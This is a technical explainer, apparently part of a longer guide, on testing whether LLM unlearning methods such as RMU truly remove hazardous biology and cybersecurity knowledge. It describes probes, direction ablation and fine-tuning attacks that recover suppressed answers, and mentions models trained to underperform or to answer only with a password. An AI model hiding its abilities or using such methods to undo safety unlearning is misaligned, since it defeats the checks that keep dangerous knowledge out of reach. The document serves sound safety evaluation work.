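A probe's high score can come from its training instead of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. The activations can't contain these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label.

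| Probe | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. The large nonlinear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but memorises far better, so its success is weaker evidence about what the activations contain. Fewer hidden units and a well-chosen weight penalty made probes more selective, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain them, did not do so reliably.

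Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to this control task. It always gives a word the same label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, which makes the control task a poor match for the real one.

For forgotten facts, a grouped split removes most of the memorisation problem, so a control with a random year for each canal should score at chance, however large the probe is. The control is still worth running because a score above chance would reveal a leak between the halves, and repeating it with new shuffles shows how much chance scores vary.

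Shuffled labels do not account for clues in the question. A surname can suggest a birthplace, and a wrong option can be implausible. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes pick up features correlated with their target even in a setup designed to prevent it. To measure the effect of these clues, the developer has to train the same probe on a model that never learned the facts.

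This baseline can be large, as an experiment with image classifiers shows. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made models forget one of ten image classes, then trained linear probes on all ten. A probe on the original model recognised 98.2% of the images from that class. A probe on a model retrained without the class still recognised 45.1%, because the model's general visual features were enough. After unlearning with SCRUB, the probe reached 46.0%, which looks like a lot of surviving knowledge compared with the 10% expected from guessing, but almost none compared with the retrained model. After unlearning with POUR-P, it reached 83.4%, well above both.

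A network with random weights is easier to obtain but makes a weaker control, because it has no general knowledge of language with which to exploit clues. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trained probes to tell memorised passages from paraphrases. After correction for ordinary differences in wording, the probes' advantage averaged 0.323 in trained Pythia-70M and 0.188 in the same network with random weights, so part of the signal comes from the architecture.

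Making a version of Zephyr-7B that was never trained on text about hazardous biology would require a new pretraining run. Researchers can instead use questions that the original model could not answer, or teach invented facts to one copy of a model and not to another.

### The linear probe of 2024

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to choose among the four answers, using half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes scored near chance in both subjects and at both model sizes, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge.

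*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on Zephyr-7B and also found low accuracy at all layers after RMU. With another method, RepNoise, the probes recovered part of the knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, where the model could still answer 37.7% of the questions by itself. So the set-up can detect surviving knowledge, at least when there is a lot of it. Leakage between the halves can't explain the low scores for RMU, since it would have raised them.

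A probe that scores near chance may still recover some knowledge. If it gets one answer in 15 from the activations and guesses the rest, it scores 30%. A developer needs about 600 test questions, roughly half of WMDP biology, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that score from guessing. Distinguishing 27% from guessing takes about 3,700 questions.

Regularisation can hide a small signal completely. Suppose scrambling has shrunk the differences between answers twentyfold but left other variation, such as the wording of the question, at full size. To make the same predictions as before, the probe needs weights 20 times as large along the answer direction. A penalty on squared weights becomes 400 times as large, so a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ acts like one of 0.04. The probe can fit its training questions with a smaller penalty by using their wording, which doesn't help on new questions. Standardising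 solves the problem if the whole activation has shrunk, but not if each entry mixes a small signal with large unrelated variation. A better test would probe the scrambled model with a wide range of penalties.

Using the answer letter as the probe's target is another limitation. To represent the correct letter in its activations, a model must understand the question, retrieve the fact, compare it with four options and identify the match. If scrambling interrupts any of these steps, a probe for the letter fails, even if the activations still identify the question and a later layer still stores the fact. The letter also may not be readable at layer 7 of the original model, in which case a probe's failure there after RMU wouldn't show that RMU removed it. Every probe curve for a scrambled model therefore needs to be compared with the original model's curve.

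### Generative probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues used free-text answers instead of multiple choice with four options. Their theorem on output suppression had suggested that a model could hide information from its own output head, so they trained a new head at each layer. Each one starts as a copy of the unlearned model's own head and learns to write the answer from that layer's activations. The loss counts only the answer tokens. They trained on 80% of the forget questions and evaluated on the other 20%, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and at most 50 passes through the data, stopping after three passes without improvement.

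| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Model | Methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 question-answer pairs about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Whether the answer implies the true one |
| MUSE-News | 100 news articles and 100 questions about BBC news | Llama-2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap with the true text |
| WMDP biology | The benchmark's questions, without the options | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Grade from another language model |

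All of these methods except RMU train on the model's output probabilities. GradDiff, for example, makes the forget texts less likely while keeping the retain texts likely, and NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as ones the model should avoid.

On TOFU, the probes recovered more than the models' outputs contained for almost every method. The difference was largest for news articles. NPO, SURE and SAM cut the overlap score from the original model's 56.3 to between 0 and 0.3, but the probes still recovered a significant amount of the text at several layers. For questions about the news, probes on the final layers did better than the outputs.

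RMU's results by layer are plotted as curves without printed values. On WMDP biology, RMU's multiple-choice score was 31.2%, lower than SimNPO's 41.6% and NPO's 42.5%, but Reisizadeh and colleagues describe RMU as substantially more vulnerable to generative probes than you would expect from that score. They conclude that linear probes can miss what a model has retained.

The published scores for RMU on TOFU measure the model's outputs. The original model scored 26.7 and the RMU model 17.4. RMU removed only about a third of the score, so leakage from the activations is unsurprising. When Reisizadeh and colleagues measured the information recovered within 64 attempts, the RMU model scored 96.7, above the original model's 84.3. Since unlearning can't have added knowledge about TOFU's fictional authors, part of that score probably comes from more varied guessing.

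### The missing never-trained model

Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report a probe on a model that was never trained on the forget set, since their "Original" model was trained on it. This missing comparison matters because the probe receives 80% of the forgotten answers during training, while the model's output head receives none. The gap between their scores therefore reflects both surviving knowledge and whatever the probe learned from those answers.

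On TOFU, the probe trains on 320 question-answer pairs, an average of 16 per author. The paper doesn't mention grouping the pairs by author, and an ordinary random split would put nearly every author in both the training and held-out sets. A probe could then learn from one question that an author writes crime novels and use this to answer another question about the same author.

The paper's example shows why the control is necessary. One question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After three unlearning methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while the probes at layer 28 all gave the right answer, 2005. But the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was international news, so a trained probe might have given the same year for a model that had never read the BBC's article.

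Comparing methods gives somewhat better evidence, since each probe receives the same training answers. If the probes on the RMU model score higher than those on the NPO model, the activations must differ in some useful way. The difference could still be in general biology knowledge, because the grades on WMDP give partial credit, and a probe can more easily write a plausible answer when more of the model's biology knowledge is intact.

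The control would be simple to add for TOFU. Its authors are invented, so a model trained only on the authors not targeted for unlearning has seen no information about the targeted ones. The same procedure can be applied to that model's activations. If its probes score as high as those on the RMU model, the experiment has not detected any surviving knowledge.

Kaleem ran a linear probe with this kind of baseline. The experiment used 108 invented people, each with one of 12 birth cities, and unlearning targeted 48 of them. A never-taught model trained only on the other 60 people. Kaleem also built models with known hidden knowledge by freezing their lower layers during unlearning, so the facts had to remain in those layers.

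| Qwen3-0.6B, at about three-quarters depth | Probe result, from 0 (never taught) to 1 (facts intact) |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with lower layers frozen | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 |

After RMU, the probe predicted the right city for 10% of the forgotten people, the same as for the never-taught model and close to the 8.3% expected from guessing. This failure is more informative than the one from 2024 because the same probe detected the facts in the frozen-layer models.

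The probe's result still does not establish that the facts were gone. Kaleem's version of RMU applied the forget loss only at the last token of the prompt and at the answer, and the probe read that same last token. The tokens of the person's name, which the loss did not target, could have kept more information. Kaleem also tried a simpler method, applying the model's own final normalisation and output head to the middle layers. With this method, a forgotten person's true city scored higher than in the never-taught model 76% of the time, though some of those layers may come before the edited ones, where the activations are unchanged. Kaleem's fine-tuning test also suggested that the facts had survived.

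### A readout based on recognition

Dingeto's method adapts the Concealed Information Test, a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. In Dingeto's version for language models, called Probe of Internal Recognition, the model reads a question with its answer options. The probe compares the activations at the last token of each option.

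Write x_j for the activation at option j. From questions that the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto computes one direction:

w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x of the wrong options)

The readout scores each option in a new question as x_j · w and picks the highest-scoring one. This linear probe has very little to fit, and ten questions were enough for it to reach 82% accuracy on gemma-2-9b.

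The baseline is the readout's accuracy on questions whose answers the model has not learned. It is usually somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because the wording of the options gives clues.

| Model | Recognition | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b, trained to underperform | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| gemma-2-9b, answers only with a password | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| gemma-2-9b, RMU | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
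| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 0.36 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.46 (0.91 before) | Not given |

Models that hide an answer keep a strong recognition signal, which mostly disappears in models after RMU. The loss was fairly specific to the targeted subject. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity from gemma-2-9b, recognition of cybersecurity fell to 0.34, below the baseline of 0.42, while biology fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51.

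Given the margins of error, probes may still recover some information after RMU. For gemma-2-9b, the 95% interval for the probe's score after RMU runs from 0.30 to 0.49. At the upper end, 28% of the original gap above the baseline would remain. A stricter analysis with nested cross-validation gave 0.300 against a baseline of 0.339, and its positive control worked, scoring 0.751. The drop is less complete on Zephyr-7B. Baselines for eight other model tests ranged from 0.28 to 0.40, and if Zephyr's lies in that range, 12% to 29% of the gap survived RMU.

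A shift or uniform shrinking at the readout layer can't explain this drop, because neither changes which of the four options scores highest.

But a shift at an earlier layer could cause a real loss of recognition. In an intact gemma-2-9b, the signal is at baseline in the early layers, peaks at layer 24 of 43 and fades towards the end. The model therefore has to compute the signal, and if scrambling shifts the activations before it is computed, the signal may never form, even if the model still stores the fact.

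Dingeto classes RMU as erasure, using a criterion independent of the readout. If a prompt, password or trigger restores the ability without changing the weights, the ability counts as concealed. If none does, it counts as erased, though Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. This definition is reasonable for someone who can only send prompts to a model, but it would count even a perfect cipher with intact later layers as erasure. The classification also depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for a working prompt.

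### How far the two 2026 studies conflict

Both studies tested Zephyr-7B after RMU on the biology questions of WMDP, and they drew opposite lessons.

| | Reisizadeh and colleagues | Dingeto |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write the answer | Recognise the answer among the options |
| What they fit | A whole output head, about 131 million weights for Zephyr-7B | One direction, 4,096 numbers |
| Comparison | The model's own output | Questions the model does not know |
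| Conclusion about RMU | Much of the knowledge is still recoverable | Recognition falls to or near the baseline |

A generative probe scores the next token by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so it is also linear at each step. The contrast between linear and nonlinear probes therefore can't explain the disagreement. The probes differ in their targets and in how much training they get. The model also helps the generative probe, because the layers below the probe process each new word of the answer. Once the probe has produced the first half of a technical term, the rest may follow from ordinary knowledge of language.

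Recognising an answer is usually easier than writing it, so we would expect knowledge that supports writing to support recognition too. It might not, for at least two reasons. The generative probe may have learned much of its skill from its training answers, which we can't rule out without a never-trained control. Or RMU may have destroyed the signal that marks an option as correct but left some of the content from which a trained reader can build an answer. Dingeto's single direction is designed to find that signal and would miss the content.

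The results are therefore compatible. Dingeto's evidence that the scrambled model no longer recognises most answers is better controlled. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim more broadly that the activations still contain the knowledge, but their experiment can't separate this from what the probe learned. A further test could settle much of the dispute. It would use the generative probe to compute the probability of each of the four options, on the same checkpoint and questions as Dingeto's readout, and repeat this on questions the original model never knew. Both methods would then give an accuracy with the same baseline.

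### Reading the outcome

A developer needs three scores from the same probe, trained separately on each model:

| Original model | Never-taught model | Scrambled model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The answers survived at this layer |
| High | Low | Low | This kind of probe can't find them at this layer |
| High | High | High | The questions or the training data give the answers away |
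| Low | Low | Low | The probe or the layer is unsuitable, so the test is uninformative |

Only the outcome in the top row is conclusive about whether the information survived scrambling. If the probe beats the never-taught baseline on unseen facts by more than chance would explain, the activations must contain the information, because the probe has no other source for it.

A low score in the second row is much weaker evidence. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) studies small models that store associations in a matrix. Its linear probes failed to recover the stored values from the raw matrix, but it does not conclude that every linear readout would fail or that the storage is nonlinear. Dingeto trained a model whose recognition signal fell to the baseline while a trigger still brought back its answers.

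A score below the baseline can be mistaken for forgetting. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* describes a model on which a new two-way probe placed every unseen sequence in the wrong class, so reversing its predictions would raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Taking the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy corrects for this, but it also raises the score expected by chance. In that study, the best corrected score over five layers reached 0.929 in 5% of runs with shuffled labels, so 0.5 would have been far too low a baseline.

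When a probe fails, the developer should report the kind of probe, the layers and token positions it covered, the number of training questions, and the smallest effect the test could detect. With half of WMDP biology as the test set, for example, the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of almost five percentage points. The developer could then fairly claim that linear probes on the last token, at layers 7 to 32, did not beat the never-taught baseline by more than that margin.

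## Reverse the change and see what returns

A probe reads a scrambled model's activations without changing the model. A developer can also try to undo the scrambling and ask the model the questions again. If a simple change brings the answers back, the scrambling had only hidden information that the weights still contained.

This reasoning works only if the change can't supply the answers. Further training on biology papers, for example, may raise a biology score because the model learns the facts again. A change could also make the model better at multiple-choice tests in general. One useful control is therefore a similar change that should do nothing, such as deleting a random direction. Another is a second test on unrelated subjects.

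A common measure of the result is the share of the lost score that returns:

share of the gap recovered = (repaired score − scrambled score) / (original score − scrambled score)

### Deleting the added direction

Direction ablation removes each activation's component along one chosen direction. Researchers find this direction by running hazardous prompts through the original and scrambled models and averaging the difference between the two models' activations.

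If RMU has only shifted the activations by c·u, this average is c·u, and deleting its direction should bring back nearly every answer. If RMU has replaced every activation with c·u, the score should stay at chance. The deleted direction is the same for every question, so it can't indicate which of the four options is right.

In 2024, two researchers tried this on the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had scrambled and released. They estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and deleted both at once throughout the model. The model had been answering hazardous prompts with gibberish, but after the deletion it wrote coherent text, and its activations were closer to the original model's.

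Reversing the change closed about 71% of the gap in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores Li and colleagues published, scores would rise from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

The repaired model sometimes produced coherent text that was incorrect. When asked for a mutation with a particular effect, the original model named one, but the repaired model replied that none was known.

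The two researchers spent only a few days on the work and did not report a control in which they deleted random directions. Their result is still hard to explain if RMU had destroyed all the knowledge, because the deletion adds no biological knowledge to the model. The result is also compatible with the weak recognition signal that Dingeto's probe found in the scrambled Zephyr-7B, because the deletion gives the later layers a cleaner input for computing that signal.

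### A shallow part and a deeper part

The two researchers concluded that RMU works at two levels. The shallow part is the long added vector, which drowns out the rest of the activation until the deletion removes it. The deeper part is whatever keeps the remaining 29% of the biology gap and 55% of the cybersecurity gap from closing.

The researchers suggested a cause for the deeper part, but their preliminary experiments on it were inconclusive. When neuron i of an MLP fires, it writes its fixed vector wᵢ into the residual stream. RMU's code changes the vectors wᵢ but not the weights that determine when a neuron fires. Neurons that fire on hazardous text therefore keep firing, but now write the random vector. If those neurons used to write something the model needed for its answers, that contribution may be gone.

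But a neuron can learn to write the random vector without losing its old function. If training only added a multiple of u to each wᵢ, deleting u would restore the old wᵢ almost exactly. The function is lost only if training also changed wᵢ in other directions. The forget loss encourages such changes, because it falls further when the MLPs cancel the original content as well as adding c·u. Comparing the weights before and after RMU would show how much of each change lies along u.

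The deeper part could also come from a flaw in the repair. The estimated direction is an average over a handful of prompts, measured at the last token only. If the added vector differs between prompts or tokens, deleting the average leaves some of that vector in place.

### A replication on Llama 3

A later replication applied the same test to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using public models that other groups had trained to forget the biology questions in WMDP. The original model scores 73.2% on these questions. Besides RMU, the replication covered NPO and GradDiff, which train on output probabilities, and IDK-AP, which trains the model to say it doesn't know. It also included versions of RMU and NPO with ILU, an added training term meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

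| Method | Share of gap recovered | Best biology score after deletion | Score before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 56.4% | 26.6% |
| RMU with ILU | 61% | 57.9% | 34.3% |
| RMU | 57% | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 42.1% | 34.9% |

Deleting random directions or a matched control direction produced no significant recovery. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. The gain therefore depends on which direction is deleted and does not come from a general improvement at answering questions. GradDiff and NPO with ILU showed no confirmed recovery.

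The replication also tested whether the RMU model with ILU was merely refusing to answer. Deleting a direction tied to refusal did not raise the model's biology score, and the 95% interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

For the methods that train on outputs, the replication tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method, and the table gives the best score. Picking the best of 16 inflates the score, but by less than 3 points on a test of this size, even if the 16 errors were independent. That is too little to explain the 30-point gain with NPO, or all of the 7-point gain with IDK-AP.

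### Recovered scores and recovered reasoning

A model can pick the right letter without being able to explain the choice, so the replication had the models write out their answers to a sample of questions and sorted the texts by whether the reasoning supported the chosen option.

| Sample | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the answer | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
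| RMU, newly correct after deletion | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct before and after | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU with ILU, newly correct after deletion | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU with ILU, correct before and after | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers had sound reasoning. But so did only about 60% of the answers that were correct all along, and 30% to 37% of those were contradictory or incoherent. In the original Llama model, the contradictory share was about 7%. Much of the poor reasoning therefore seems to be damage from unlearning that the deletion didn't repair, rather than a sign that the recovered scores are spurious.

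The samples were small. The percentages are all consistent with samples of 30 answers, which would give the 40% a margin of error of about 18 points, so the difference between 40% and 63% could be chance.

Some newly correct answers must also be lucky guesses. Suppose the repaired RMU model retrieves the answers to some questions and picks at random among the options on the rest. To score 53.9%, it must retrieve about 38.5% of the answers and guess another 15.4% correctly. Lucky guesses would then make up 29% of its correct answers, and we wouldn't expect sound reasoning behind those guesses.

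The 57% recovery already allows for guessing, because lucky guesses raise the scrambled, repaired and original scores alike. It measures how much information about the right option the model can use again, while the written answers measure whether the model can also use that information in an explanation. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the 57% by 40% and conclude that only 23% of the knowledge returned.

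The NPO model is the extreme case, because it recovered 64% of the gap yet writes incoherent text whatever the prompt. It chose the right letter 56% of the time, which it couldn't do by favouring one letter, so some information about the answers must have survived. But the repaired model would be of little use to anyone who wanted an explanation.

### Steering in five languages

A possible weakness of deletion experiments is that researchers estimate the direction from prompts about the forgotten topic. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, avoided this by using invented facts. They translated the TOFU questions about fictitious authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and then made the models forget two of the 200 authors. Their main unlearning method, DPO, trains a model to prefer "I don't know"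 to the true answer.

To find the direction, the researchers made a second copy of the model forget a different set of authors, then compared its activations with those of the model that had forgotten nothing. The resulting vectors came from questions about other people, so they could not contain the facts under test. When the researchers subtracted these vectors from the first unlearned model's activations as it answered, the model recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma.

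The vectors came from English questions only, but they also restored answers in the other four languages. Vectors from Chinese questions worked too. This suggests that unlearning had added a signal that suppresses answers whatever the language of the question.

Random vectors of the same size also brought back a little, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. Xiang and colleagues think that a large random disturbance dilutes the suppression. In the Llama replication, random directions had no effect, probably because the changes were much smaller. Deleting a random direction typically changes an activation by less than 2% of its length, while Xiang and colleagues subtracted vectors at least half as long as the activation.

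The 50% and 90% are upper estimates, because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength on the same forgotten questions they used for scoring, to find the most that someone could extract. They also did not test RMU. The methods they tested, including gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, train on outputs. In Qwen, DPO mainly changed the late layers and left the early and middle ones nearly unchanged, whereas RMU changes the activations at layer 7. Only the study's design, which derives the repair from facts unrelated to those in the test, carries over to RMU.

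### The layers that RMU leaves alone

The experiments so far change a model's activations while it runs. The weights give a more direct reason to expect that knowledge survives, because RMU changes few of them. In Zephyr-7B, RMU rewrites the output vectors of 14,336 neurons in each of three layers. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so this changes about 176 million of the model's 7.2 billion weights, or 2.4%. RMU leaves the 24 layers after layer 7 unchanged.

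Any fact that those later layers supply is therefore still in the model, and only the contribution of the edited MLPs could have been lost. Li and colleagues gave this reason for suspecting that RMU mostly obfuscates. The 2.4% is not an estimate of the share of knowledge lost, though, because many answers can depend on a few early neurons.

Li and colleagues tested this concern by training an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity texts it was supposed to forget, and its cybersecurity score recovered. They used the first release of their method and benchmark, before they simplified the method into RMU. They pointed out that the result matters less for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company can apply unlearning after all other training.

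The experiment is ambiguous evidence about what the weights held. The model trained on texts that cover the forgotten subject, so it may have relearned some of the answers from them.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used training text less closely related to the answers. After training on general wiki information about the Harry Potter books, an unlearned model could again reproduce memorised passages word for word. General information about a novel doesn't normally contain its exact wording, so the passages had most likely survived in the weights.

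### Training on arithmetic

The Llama replication also trained the unlearned models on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems with no biology that a model could use to answer the WMDP questions.

| Method | Biology, before → after | Share of gap recovered | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
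| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% → 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% → 57.1% |

RMU gives the clearest result in the table. Its biology score rose by 41 points while its general knowledge score (MMLU) fell slightly, so the model had not simply become better at tests. GradDiff's MMLU score, by contrast, rose by 30 points from chance level, so its biology gain may reflect a general repair of a broken model.

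In the Llama model, deleting a direction left 43% of RMU's gap unrecovered, but arithmetic training left only 8%. Most of the deeper part, which the deletion missed, was therefore still in the weights rather than destroyed. The remaining 8% is 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the margin of error for a difference between two scores on this test. RMU may not have caused this loss, because arithmetic training could also lower the original model's biology score.

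It isn't clear why training on arithmetic should undo the scrambling. The edited neurons may also fire weakly on ordinary text, in which case any further training would tend to weaken their output. Alternatively, the later layers may adjust to the added vector. Measuring the activations again after the training could distinguish these explanations, since the increase in the activations' length would shrink in the first case and remain in the second.

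ILU seems to have partly protected RMU, since only 61% of the gap returned. But *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), which describes ILU, used GSM8K in the added training term. If the public model was made this way, the replication tested the defence against the same data used to train it. The study reports that ILU also held up against fine-tuning on other data. It also found that ordinary RMU's forgetting weakened rapidly during fine-tuning, in line with the replication.

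Resistance to fine-tuning is different from deletion. Removing one direction from the RMU model with ILU also recovered 61% of the gap without any training.

### Train on some facts, test on others

Training on arithmetic may be too far from the forgotten subject to bring everything back, and training on text about the subject may teach the answers again. Deeb and Roger try to avoid both problems. They divide the forgotten facts at random into a training set T and a test set V, train the unlearned model on T, and score it on V. They choose the facts so that knowing the ones in T doesn't help anyone guess the ones in V. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out.

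The unlearning covered both T and V. Training on T can restore the answers in V if the unlearning suppressed a whole subject, but not if it removed the facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains that training makes the model "try" to answer, which doesn't help if the information is gone.

Deeb and Roger's standard for removal is strict:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The claim that the weights are empty means that the mutual information is zero, so the final weights would not be predictably different if the answer had been different. High accuracy on V disproves this claim, since those answers could only have come from U(θ).

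Each experiment used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing, and Deeb and Roger repeated it with a second split. They tested dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP that they had cut from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing overlapping ones. Their main model was Llama 3 8B.

They also checked that the facts were independent. They gave random birth years to invented people, then took a model that had never seen any of these facts and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so training on some birth years hardly helps with others. Many probe experiments lack this kind of control, in which the model was never taught the facts.

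For everything the models had learned in pretraining, at least 88% of the accuracy came back, whether the unlearning method was RMU, gradient difference or training on wrong answers. This number isn't comparable with a share of the gap, because Deeb and Roger define it as a ratio of two accuracies on V after both models have trained on T:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

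If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the model scores 61.6% after the change is reversed. A model that had lost all the information and guessed would score about 25%, which is still a recovery rate of 36%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the 88% recovery rate falls to 81%.

Deeb and Roger varied the weight of the retain loss to test whether the knowledge had survived only because the developer also wanted to protect the model's other abilities. In the test on dates of events, they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material to be retained fell to 25%. Training on T still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates.

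They also ran the test on the scrambled Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues, the model from the 2024 deletion experiment. Most of its lost accuracy returned. So the deeper part in that model can't be mainly destroyed knowledge either, at least on the filtered questions.

### When little comes back

For the invented birthdays, which the models had learned by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is about the rate the model never taught the birthdays would achieve. So the test does not always produce a high recovery rate, which makes RMU's failure to pass it more informative.

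Deeb and Roger say that a negative result doesn't show that the facts are gone. Training on T can bring back V only if a common mechanism hides both. If unlearning had hidden each fact in its own way, for example in different layers, training on one would not bring back another, even if all of them were still in the weights.

They tested part of this worry with a model built to hide facts selectively. They taught it invented birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then made it forget some of them while keeping the first half fixed, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays but stayed at 82% on the others. Training on T restored accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The method can therefore detect facts that are hidden fairly selectively, though perhaps not if every fact is hidden in a separate place.

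*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) shows how much a result can depend on the repair. It divided WMDP into three parts, A, B and C, and unlearned them in stages with a version of RMU. The table gives the recovery rate on part A after training the same unlearned model on other parts.

| Trained on | With multiple-choice questions | With ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Part C | 0.06 | 0.48 |
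| Part B | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Parts B and C | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Every run started with the same weights, so what they contained can't have depended on which text the researchers tried next. Yet someone who had tried only the multiple-choice questions from part C would have concluded that almost nothing of part A was left.

The share of a gap that a repair recovers is therefore the minimum that was hidden. If 57% returns and the controls hold, at least 57% was hidden. The other 43% may have been destroyed, or the repair may have been too crude to recover it, as was true for most of the 43% in the Llama model. Failed repairs are evidence of destruction only if they are of different kinds and have worked on models with facts known to be hidden. Even then, they don't show exactly how much was destroyed.

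## Decide what deletion claim the evidence allows

After the tests, the developer has to say what they support. Five claims cover most cases, and they run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Has RMU met it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not answer | Questions in new wordings, formats and languages, with many attempts at each | Mostly, on multiple-choice tests |
| No linear probe reads the answer | Probes at every changed layer, a never-taught model for comparison, and enough questions to detect a small effect | Nearly. Early probes scored close to chance, but Dingeto's readout probably stayed above its baseline on Zephyr-7B |
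| No tested probe reads the answer | The same for nonlinear and generative probes, with a list of the probes | Disputed, because the generative probes that recovered answers had no never-taught control |
| A stated amount of retraining does not bring the answer back | Fine-tuning on related and unrelated text, at several learning rates | No. Training on arithmetic closed 92% of the gap in Llama 3 |
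| The model is statistically close to one never trained on the data | A proof, or a training procedure that guarantees it | No |

A developer who used RMU could therefore report that the model fails the tested questions and that linear probes recover little, but would also have to report that brief retraining restores most of the knowledge.

Even the claim that the model does not answer requires testing with varied questions. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts and then applied several unlearning methods, but not RMU. Methods that train on the model's outputs often suppressed answers only to the wordings used in training. In 77% to 87% of the models these methods produced, new paraphrases still revealed the facts.

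The order of the claims is only rough, because a model that never saw the data can sometimes answer anyway. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, Yang and Yeung examined a model trained without the forgotten authors. Its loss on the forgotten answers was between 0.5 and 2, against about 8 on comparable questions that no model had learned, because it had picked up the style from the other answers. On WMDP's biology questions, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A model that never saw the data could use such clues to beat 25%, so a scrambled model that scores 25% doesn't necessarily resemble one that never saw the data.

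### Exact and certified unlearning

"Close to a model never trained on the data" has a formal definition. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and F,

U(A(D), D, F) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different models. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining without the forgotten facts, the loss on nine facts in ten typically differed between runs by at most 0.93. A single retrained model is therefore only one sample of the models that training without those facts can produce.

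Retraining from scratch is exact by definition, and two designs reduce the computation it requires. Sharded training, which *SoK* (2026) describes, splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so deleting a record means retraining only one model. More shards reduce the computation per deletion but leave more models to train and maintain. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) instead logs the original training and replays it without the forgotten data. The replayed weights matched the intended result bit for bit in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the developer must set up the log before training, and deleting a large amount of text scattered through the data, as text about biology would be, requires nearly a full replay.

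Certified unlearning relaxes the definition. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call a procedure (ε, δ)-unlearning if some comparison procedure Ā, which never sees F, satisfies

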